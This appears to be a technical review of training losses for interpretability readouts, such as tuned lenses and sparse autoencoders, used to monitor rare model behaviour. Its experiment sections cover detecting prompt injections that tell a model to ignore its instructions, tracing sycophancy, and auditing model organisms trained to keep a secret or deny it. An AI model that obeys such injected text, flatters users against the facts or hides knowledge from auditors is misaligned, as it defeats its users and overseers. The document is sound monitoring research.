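Many large models run in BF16, a low-precision 16-bit format. In BF16, a change that should have had no effect moved the output by more than the 0.00082 nats from the missed token. Switching to different attention code moved it by almost as much as the final-layer error of the GPT-2 lenses. A difference of 0.001 nats between two lenses therefore means little if the researchers measured each lens against a separate BF16 run of the model.

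The error is still visible after rounding if you look at the token's probability directly. Rounding a logit near 20 to BF16 changes it by at most 0.0625, which alters the token's relative probability by about 6 percent, while the lens in the example is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Researchers can therefore learn more about rare tokens by comparing their probabilities separately than by comparing total KL.

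FP16 can round the target probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a probability of 0.00000001 becomes zero. In one of the Qwen tests, this happened to about 38 percent of all probabilities. Once a token's target probability is zero, forward KL no longer pushes up the readout's probability for that token.

PyTorch's KL functions introduce errors when two distributions are very similar, and can return negative values. This affects interpretability researchers who score each connection inside a model by the KL that results from removing it. In three GPT-2 tests in FP32, between 19 and 59 percent of these scores were negative or off by more than 10 percent. Almost all the errors were in scores below one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. But a connection that matters only for a very improbable token would also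 have a tiny score, so these errors could hide it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small network that started as an exact copy of its target. The correct gradient was zero, but rounding made it slightly nonzero, and the Adam optimizer turned this noise into full-size steps. After 300 steps in FP32 at the highest learning rate, the network's top prediction differed from the target's in up to 47 percent of cases. With plain gradient descent, the network barely changed. Calculating the KL directly from the logits, with a formula that avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers, kept the network an exact copy. A lens on the output of the model's last layer also starts as an exact match, because it reproduces the model's prediction without any translation.

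The problem probably doesn't extend to lenses on earlier layers. When the researchers started a language model only close to its target, the more accurate calculation didn't measurably change the result.

### Itakura–Saito loss

Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

D_IS(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss gives a tenfold underestimate a penalty of 6.7, whether p is one in ten or one in a billion. A tenfold overestimate gets a penalty of 1.4, so the asymmetry is the opposite of forward KL's.

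It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they actually believe. To see why, suppose an event has probability p, and a forecaster who reports q pays 1/q + ln q if it happens and ln q if it doesn't. The expected payment is

p/q + ln q.

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to q is (q − p)/q², which is zero only when q = p. The expected payment has its minimum at that point, where it equals 1 + ln p. Subtracting this minimum from the expected payment gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

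The squared difference between logarithms, (ln p − ln q)², also depends only on the ratio of p to q, but it isn't proper. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, the overall chance of the event is their average, 0.00505. The average Itakura–Saito loss is smallest when q equals 0.00505, whereas the average squared log error is smallest when q equals the geometric mean, 0.001.

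When several contexts share an activation and a lens must give them all the same output, the ideal output under both forward KL and Itakura–Saito loss is the arithmetic mean of the model's outputs. The choice between the two losses matters when the lens has to give up accuracy on some tokens to gain it on others, or when training stops early.

Itakura–Saito loss could also make training unstable. Its gradient with respect to a rare token's logit is about 1 − p/q. In the missed-token example, this gradient pushes the logit up with a magnitude of about 10,000, compared with 0.0001 under forward KL. One token at one position could outweigh everything else in a batch. Capping the gradient's magnitude would keep the step small, but that token would still largely determine the step's direction.

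The loss also weights every token equally when applied to the whole vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and most are implausible in any given context, so a lens would use much of its limited capacity to match the probabilities of irrelevant word fragments to within a small factor.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a family of losses that includes less extreme options. Each one adds up the error between the true probability and the estimate, with more weight on small probabilities when α is larger:

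loss = ∫ (t − p) · t^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

The loss is half the squared error at α = 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2. At α = 1 it is p ln(p/q) − p + q, which sums to forward KL over the vocabulary because P and Q each sum to one. For a fixed ratio between p and q, the loss is proportional to p^(2−α).

| α | Loss | Cost of the same relative error on a token 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
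| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 10,000 times smaller |
| 1 | Forward KL | 100 times smaller |
| 1.5 | Equal penalties for too high and too low by the same factor | 10 times smaller |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | The same |

The formula for α = 1 also offers a way to give a watch list extra weight in lens training. Multiplying a token's part of the KL, p ln(p/q), by a constant would move the minimum of the loss away from q = p. In the soup example, a weight of 10 on "poisoned" would raise the lens's ideal output for it from 0.05 to 0.34. Multiplying the whole expression p ln(p/q) − p + q keeps the minimum at q = p, because each token's term is smallest there whatever its weight.

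For a token with a probability of 0.0001, a weight of 1,000 would raise the loss from missing it to 0.82 nats, which is comparable to a lens's other errors. The gradient on its logit would be about 0.1, compared with 10,000 under Itakura–Saito loss. These figures are calculated, and the weighting hasn't been tested. A lens with limited capacity would probably lose some accuracy on other tokens.

### Estimating how often a rare token appears

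Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss to compare methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, resembling text such as hexadecimal code, Python, English and Spanish. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find how often each token was the model's top prediction. They chose up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few to estimate these frequencies by ordinary sampling.

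The researchers compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the target token, using gradients to find changes that raise that token's logit. It then weights each successful input to correct for how much more often the search selects it than random sampling would. One version changes each input position independently, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that work together.

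Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that triggers it. The better of its two versions records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a component along one important direction and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, so about 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

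| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

These are average Itakura–Saito losses, so lower is better. Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every size, but its estimates were still rough. A method would score 1.48 if its estimates were all too low by a factor of 3.8, or all too high by a factor of about 11.

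Recombining activations remained less accurate even with many more samples, because it treats the component and the remainder as independent when they aren't. Wu and Hilton still consider it promising for cases where a search would fail. For instance, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

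The ranking also depends on how researchers treat estimates of zero. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, which has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know these frequencies in practice. Their loss adds a small constant to t in the weight t^(−α), so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty.

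The same benchmark also included a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. With α = 1.5, it had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. Recombined activations did better under Itakura–Saito loss. Their estimates were less accurate overall but tended to be too high, and this loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. The choice of loss can therefore change which method is preferred, even when the estimates stay the same.

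*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs for a fixed prompt. The researchers train a copy of the model to produce these outputs more often, then use it for importance sampling. The training doesn't need any examples of the outputs.

They tested this on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For events where a particular token appeared, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute for training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. In the same study, the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which makes small changes to existing answers, didn't find any of the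 events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than training a second one. They periodically shift the sampling effort toward unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest that the event is more likely. A readout with wrong probabilities can still be useful here if it ranks the unfinished answers well. In this family of methods, copies of an answer share its original statistical weight, so a poor ranking makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

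### Contexts that never appear in training

The costs so far apply to a single context. Training averages them over a body of text:

average loss = Σ (frequency of context) × (loss in that context).

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 in a context that occurs at one in a million positions, and the lens gives it 0.0001. The forward KL in that context is about 8 nats, but it adds only 0.000008 nats to the average. The token's Itakura–Saito loss there is about 9,000, which adds 0.009 to the average, so the error would be harder to ignore.

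A context that never appears in the training text contributes nothing to the loss under any divergence, including reverse KL and squared error. Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on about 66 million tokens, so a context that makes up one in a billion positions would have a 6 percent chance of appearing at all.

A lens can still work in a context that was absent from its training data. It applies the same translator everywhere, so it may decode an unusual activation correctly if the model represents the information much as it does in the training contexts. Otherwise, training can't correct the lens, because the data contains no examples of that context.

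### Giving unusual contexts more weight

The most direct remedy is to also train the lens on text in which the behavior occurs, which requires knowing what the behavior looks like or how to trigger it. Importance sampling can help by finding inputs that produce a chosen output, and those inputs could then be added to the training data.

Researchers can also give more weight to unusual contexts already in the data. This changes the training target, and the benefit depends on whether the activations distinguish those contexts from ordinary ones. In the earlier example, 100 contexts share an activation, and a token has probability 0.2 in one context and 0.000001 in each of the others. The table shows the output of a lens trained with forward KL for different ways of combining the contexts.

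| Training objective | Lens's output in all 100 contexts | In the unusual context | In the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.002 | 100 times too low | 2,000 times too high |
| Unusual context weighted 50 times | 0.067 | 3 times too low | 67,000 times too high |
| Smallest possible worst-case loss | 0.076 | 2.6 times too low | 76,000 times too high |

The extra weight makes the token much easier to notice, but a monitor still can't distinguish the unusual context from the others. The worst-case solution would stay at 0.076 if the unusual context were one in a million instead of one in 100. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.05 would then raise 999,999 false alarms for each correct one.

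Reweighting is more useful when the activations in the unusual context do differ from those in other contexts, but the lens has used its capacity on more common distinctions. The lens can then learn to separate the unusual context from the others, though it loses some accuracy elsewhere.

Tilted risk increases the weight of difficult examples automatically. If L₁, …, L_N are the losses on N training examples, it minimizes

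(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ)].

This approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches zero and the largest loss as t grows. The gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(t·Lᵢ). Anthropic's probe loss uses similar exponential weights, but computes them from the probe's scores.

The table below uses a batch of 1,000 contexts, in which 999 have a loss of 0.6 nats and one has a loss of 8 nats. Its last column gives the effective number of examples, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Smaller values mean noisier training.

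| t | Weight of the difficult context | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 410 |
| 1 | 62% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 1.0 |

A moderate tilt gives the difficult context nearly 40 times its normal weight. Training depends mostly on that context at t = 1 and almost entirely on it at t = 2.

The difficult context also may not be important. It might be garbled text, or a position where the activation lacks information that later attention layers will supply. No lens can remove the error in the second case, but a large tilt would still give it heavy weight in training.

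Tilting hardly changes how much an improbable token counts in an ordinary context. Missing a token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the loss by only 0.00082 nats, so with t = 1 the context's weight rises by less than 0.1 percent. Extra weight on tokens and extra weight on contexts therefore address different failures.

### Sparse autoencoders for rare concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also tend to miss concepts that rarely appear in their training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work that found features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but not for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. That work suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

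Their alternative is to specialize a general SAE in one subject. They start with a small sample of relevant text, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and continue training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then used that text to specialize a 16,384-feature SAE for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given further training on general web text. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promoted most strongly. This measure is convenient, but a feature can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

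Retrieving passages by meaning worked better than retrieving them by shared keywords, which did poorly on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on text in the new format. A safety team with only a few examples of a dangerous behavior could likewise end up with features that depend on the style of those examples.

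Another test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of male professors and female nurses. It relied heavily on gender, so the researchers removed the gender-related features. Accuracy on the worst-served group was then 76.0 percent with a general SAE and 88.5 percent with an SAE specialized using five biographies as the starting sample. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0 and 89.5 percent, so most of the advantage disappeared. Both SAEs used the ordinary average loss, so the improvement came from the choice of data.

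Muhamed and colleagues tested tilted risk separately by training a 64-feature SAE on children's stories. They used a tilt of one billion and 64 examples per batch, so each step depended almost entirely on the example with the largest loss. The reconstruction error on rare tokens was lower and more consistent than with ordinary training, but the average error was slightly higher.

The researchers also applied tilted risk to the physics SAE. Rare words then made up a larger share of the words it covered, and the share grew with the tilt. But the researchers scaled each SAE's total coverage to 100 percent, so this comparison doesn't show whether the tilted SAE covered more rare words in absolute terms.

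Large tilts made features respond to a wider range of text. A language model's descriptions of these features predicted their activity more accurately, which may make them easier to use. But the researchers describe this as trading precision for recall, because a broad feature is more likely to respond to a rare concept and also to harmless text on related subjects. They add that large tilts can make training slower and numerically unstable.

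For monitoring, they suggest labelling features for rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one becomes strongly active. The usefulness of this would depend on how often those features also activate on ordinary traffic. They tested specialized SAEs on physics, toxic language, biographies and children's stories, and list AI safety among the areas that still need testing.

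## What monitoring experiments show about the choice of loss

A loss can make a readout's probabilities more accurate without improving the monitor that uses them. To test whether a loss improves the monitor, researchers would have to train two readouts that differ only in their loss, give both to the same monitor, and count how often each reveals a rare behavior. For probes, Cunningham and colleagues came close by varying the loss and comparing successful attacks at a fixed refusal rate. There is less evidence on lenses because most experiments compare different kinds of readout, such as a trained lens and the logit lens. The main exception is the work on OmniLens by Pettyjohn and colleagues, who trained some lenses with the top-k loss and others with the sampled-tail loss, then used both on the same tasks.

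### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text that an attacker inserts into a model's input to override its instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens could detect these attacks on Pythia 12B. They gave the model questions from nine multiple-choice datasets, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

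For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave each answer option at every layer. They then fitted an outlier detector to these records using only normal prompts, so it saw no attacks before the test. They did the same with the logit lens. A third method used no lens and measured how far the activation at the middle layer was from its usual values. The table gives the AUROC for five of the datasets, using the detector that worked better with the tuned lens on most of them.

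| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer activation | Model's accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8%, 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |

The tuned lens detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.00 on five of the nine datasets, and the method without a lens did so on those five and one more. Detection was best where the attack most damaged the model's answers. The experiment varied the readout but not the loss, and the attacks were neither rare nor subtle.

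Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and two Llama models and added a tenth dataset. The rows labelled "five" below show averages over the five datasets on which the tuned lens was nearly perfect in 2023.

| Model and datasets | Logit lens | Top-k loss | Sampled-tail loss | Full KL, unrestricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, five | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2, ten | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
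| 8B, five | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 8B, ten | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.893 | 0.898 |
| 70B, five | 0.999 | | 0.997 | |
| 70B, ten | 0.862 | | 0.889 | |

The top-k and sampled-tail lenses both had rank 64, so comparing their columns comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. The columns barely differ. The largest gap is 0.010, in favor of top-k, even though the top-k loss had produced a much higher KL in the early layers of GPT-2.

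The logit lens did about as well as the trained lenses on the five easier datasets. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that the logit lens's poor results in 2023 were specific to Pythia. The two protocols also differ in that the 2023 prompts included worked examples, while the later ones didn't, and only the later study standardized the data before fitting the detector.

Standardization could hide differences between losses. It replaces each log-probability x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on normal prompts. If a second lens always gives ax + b instead of x, with a positive, its standardized value is

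[(ax + b) − (aμ + b)] / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is the same as for the first lens. A lens that made one answer 1,000 times too improbable on every prompt would therefore lead to exactly the same alarms as an accurate one. The detector responds only to changes from the lens's usual output, so it doesn't need correct probabilities.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also included the model's final answer probabilities in each record the monitor saw. On the 8B model, the attack switched the answer to the planted option in 93 percent of examples in the median dataset. The monitor might therefore have detected many of these attacks from the final probabilities, without the lens.

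At 70B, the trained lens had a higher AUROC than the logit lens on some of the harder datasets, with 0.80 versus 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 versus 0.56 on SciQ. These figures come from only 200 examples per dataset. They favor training a lens but provide no evidence about which loss to use, because the table includes only one trained lens at this size.

Even an AUROC of 0.997 doesn't show that the monitor would work on rare attacks, because that requires high recall at very low false-positive rates. For the smaller models, the experiment held out about 500 normal prompts per dataset, so it couldn't measure false-positive rates much below 0.2 percent.

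The lenses differed more in prediction depth, the first layer after which a lens's top prediction stops changing. On the 8B model, prediction depth was on average four to five layers earlier for the unrestricted lens trained with full KL than for the rank-64 lenses trained with approximations of the KL. Rank and loss both changed in this comparison, so either could be responsible. Although the lenses detected injections equally well, a researcher estimating when the model settles on an answer could reach a different conclusion depending on the lens.

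### Choosing where to add a missing fact

Some questions require two steps of recall. To say where a film's director was born, a model must first recall who the director is. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that tries to supply this first step. They ran the model on an explicit prompt, which names the intermediate person or thing, and on an implicit prompt, which doesn't. The difference between the two prompts' activations at a layer is the "memory". They then added this vector, multiplied by a strength τ, while the model processed the implicit prompt.

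The lens's only role is to choose the layer. At each layer, the researchers compared the probability that the lens gave the correct answer under the two prompts, and they chose the layer with the largest difference. They then measured how much of the best possible improvement that layer achieved:

(E_chosen − P₀) / (E_best − P₀),

where P₀ is the model's original probability for the answer and E is its probability after the memory is added. The table shows the results for the 8B model on 200 questions.

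| How the layer was chosen | Share of possible gain, τ = 2 | Share of possible gain, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-tail lens | 100% | 61% |
| Top-k lens | 82% | 34% |
| Full KL lens, unrestricted rank | 77% | 59% |
| Logit lens | 82% | 34% |
| Always the final layer | 82% | 34% |

The top-k lens and the logit lens both chose the final layer, so they did no better than always using the final layer, which requires no lens. At τ = 4, the layer chosen by the sampled-tail lens raised the answer's average probability from 1.3 percent to about 5.5 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for the final layer. On the 70B model, the sampled-tail lens's choice achieved 82 percent of the possible gain, compared with 66 percent for the final layer, but the lens chose the layer just before the last.

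This experiment provides the best evidence from OmniLens that the loss matters. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the top-k and sampled-tail lenses with the same rank and training schedule, using three random seeds for each. Layer selection with the sampled-tail lens gave layer 18 or 19 every time. With the top-k lens, it gave the final layer twice and layer 10 once, where the gain was only 20 percent of the maximum. The target output was fairly improbable in ordinary contexts, with an average starting probability of 1.3 percent at 8B and 2.9 percent at 70B, but it was still thousands of times more likely than a one-in-a-million token.

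One possible explanation is that the top-k loss doesn't control how much probability the lens gives to the tail. If a lens gives the tail too much probability at the middle layers, every plausible answer gets less, and the difference between the two prompts shrinks. The largest difference would then tend to appear near the end of the network. Pettyjohn and colleagues similarly suggest that the top-k loss focuses the lens on the leading tokens of the final output.

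The full-KL result complicates this explanation. The sampled-tail loss is an unbiased estimate of full KL, so a lens trained on full KL should have the same advantage. Instead, it did worse than the sampled-tail lens at both strengths, and the selected layer ranged from 22 to the final layer across seeds. But the full-KL lens also had unrestricted rank and read activations from slightly different places. The top-k and sampled-tail lenses weren't perfectly matched either, since the top-k loss scored 512 tokens per position and the sampled-tail loss 1,536.

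The advantage also appeared only when the added memory was unusually strong. At τ = 1, the final layer was the best choice on these questions. At τ = 4, even the sampled-tail lens's layer changed the model's top prediction in 83 percent of examples, and the final layer changed it in 95 percent. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, which wouldn't be available when monitoring for unknown behavior.

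### Finding toxicity and reducing it

The toxicity experiment is closer to a monitor with a watch list. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran 200 toxic prompts through each model and used a lens to decode what each attention head, one of many in a layer that move information separately, added to the residual stream at the last token. They scored each head by how many of its top 50 decoded tokens were on a list of toxic words. They then tried to make the model's answers less toxic, either by setting the output of the 15 highest-scoring heads to zero or by subtracting a direction associated with toxic words from the attention layers containing those heads.

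| Lens on the 8B model | Toxic tokens found | Share from top five heads | Change in toxicity, heads set to zero | Change in toxicity, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-tail loss | 9,395 | 35% | −16.7% | −17.6% |
| Top-k loss | 24,641 | 20% | +0.4% | −27.8% |
| Full KL, unrestricted rank | 62,121 | 19% | −0.8% | −23.3% |
| Logit lens | 94,077 | 16% | −7.3% | −17.7% |

All four lenses gave the highest score to the same head, and the three trained lenses did so again with two more random seeds each. But the top-k lens found 2.6 times as many toxic tokens as the sampled-tail lens, including many in the first half of the network, where the sampled-tail lens found almost none. These early tokens could be false alarms from tail tokens whose probabilities the top-k loss never lowered, or real signals that the sampled-tail lens missed. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because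 the experiment had no independent record of which heads carried toxic content. On GPT-2, the top-k lens found fewer toxic tokens than the sampled-tail lens (16,582 versus 23,858).

The better loss also depended on the intervention. Setting heads to zero worked only when the heads were chosen with the sampled-tail lens or the logit lens. Subtracting a direction worked best with the top-k lens's choices, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Each result comes from a single run on 100 prompts, and the researchers warn that differences of a few percentage points may be noise. The experiment was designed to make toxicity common and included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

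Pettyjohn and colleagues then used the sampled-tail lens to compare six places in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP layers. On the 8B model, the lens showed the least toxicity in MLP outputs, but changing them reduced the toxicity of the answers the most, by 34 percent. It showed a lot of toxicity in MLP inputs, but changing those made the answers more toxic. The rank correlation between visible toxicity and intervention success was −0.43.

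With only six places, random rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 40 percent of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that visible toxicity predicts failure. It does show that the place where a behavior is easiest to see isn't always the best place to change it. Detection only requires the behavior to be visible, so a loss that helps researchers choose where to intervene won't necessarily improve detection. The best place to intervene also differed between models. Changing the input to the attention layers worked best on GPT-2 but had almost no effect on the 8B model.

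### Comparing two likely answers

Two other studies used tuned lenses to compare two specific tokens at each layer. Both tokens were usually plausible answers, so these studies provide little evidence about rare outputs.

*Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether two models that give the same answer also depend on the same parts of the question. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and measured the change in the log-ratio of "yes" to "no". These changes showed very little agreement across five open models in the first half of the network and more toward the end. The researchers made these measurements with the logit lens, then repeated the analysis with tuned lenses to check whether the choice of lens mattered.

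The researchers found no sign that tuned lenses did better than an untrained lens, even though the tuned lenses were trained with full forward KL on other questions from the same dataset, which should have favored them. They call this small check exploratory, and it covered only a few layers and didn't vary the loss. Most losses should also agree on the log-ratio of two common tokens, because they all penalize errors on tokens that the model considers likely.

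*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* used tuned lenses to track sycophancy as three open models reasoned through questions. The prompt suggested an answer, sometimes attributing it to a Stanford professor. At ten points in the reasoning, the researchers compared the logit of the suggested answer with the logit of the answer the model had given without the suggestion. The model sometimes started out favoring its own answer and moved toward the suggested one, and sometimes did the reverse. The researchers concluded that the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the model will be sycophantic.

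On questions with a correct answer, the three models adopted the suggestion in 8 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers trained every lens with the same loss and didn't compare the tuned lens with any other lens. They also traced sycophancy-related SAE features, which showed broadly similar trends, but they describe that analysis as illustrative only.

### Models trained to keep a secret

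Researchers can test readouts more directly if they train a model to hide something they already know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a guessing game in which each version gave hints about one secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to imitate.

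The researchers averaged the logit lens's probabilities over each answer at layer 32, removed the words the model had written, and took the top tokens as guesses. They also used an existing SAE at the same layer and matched its most active features to words. The table shows how often each method found the secret in at least one of ten answers.

| Method | One guess per answer | Five guesses per answer |
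|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |
| Another language model reading the hints | 95% | |

The 20-point gap between the lens and the SAE is a difference of four models out of 20. The researchers note that a lens is well suited to single-token secrets. The model was extremely unlikely to output the secret word but needed it for every hint, so the internal signal was common and easier to detect than a behavior that depends on a rare trigger.

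A tuned lens trained on the model's own hints could do worse than the logit lens on this test, because its target would almost never include the secret word. A lens trained on the original Gemma might still show the word. The study included no trained lens, so both of these are predictions.

The same group tested harder secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), adding a model that knew the user's gender but denied it and one that followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The logit lens and SAEs helped the auditor in most settings, and lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE features. The most effective method, which needed no access to the activations, was to write the beginning of a confession and let the model complete it.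 This revealed the secret more than 90 percent of the time for the two new models.

Readouts were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The model could refuse without using the secret, so the activations often didn't contain it, and no choice of loss can correct that. The researchers used existing SAEs and didn't retrain them with a different loss.

The results of such tests also depend on how researchers train the secret-keeping model. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the guessing-game and gender models only on conversations related to their secrets. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made the readouts look unrealistically effective on the guessing game. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat data fixed the problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that the training method strongly affects how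 easy a test model is to interpret. A comparison of two losses on one such model might therefore not hold for another.

Changing the lens has sometimes made a modest difference. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that a 7-billion-parameter model represented internally but suppressed in its output. In the later-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found suppressed answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. Neither lens is trained on a loss, so the comparison concerns only how they translate activations.

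The choice of words to look for can matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a test model that sometimes emits a special marker. The researchers tried to predict the marker from activations just before the answer begins. They scored the output of the same Jacobian lens with an existing word list and with an extended one.

| Test prompts | AUROC, existing list | AUROC, extended list |
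|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

With the longer list, the median rose from 0.531, barely better than guessing, to 0.717. On the WildChat prompts, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) reached only 0.562. The gain from the longer list was much larger than any difference between the top-k and sampled-tail losses in the prompt-injection test, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. On the Triggers prompts, neither list did much better than chance.
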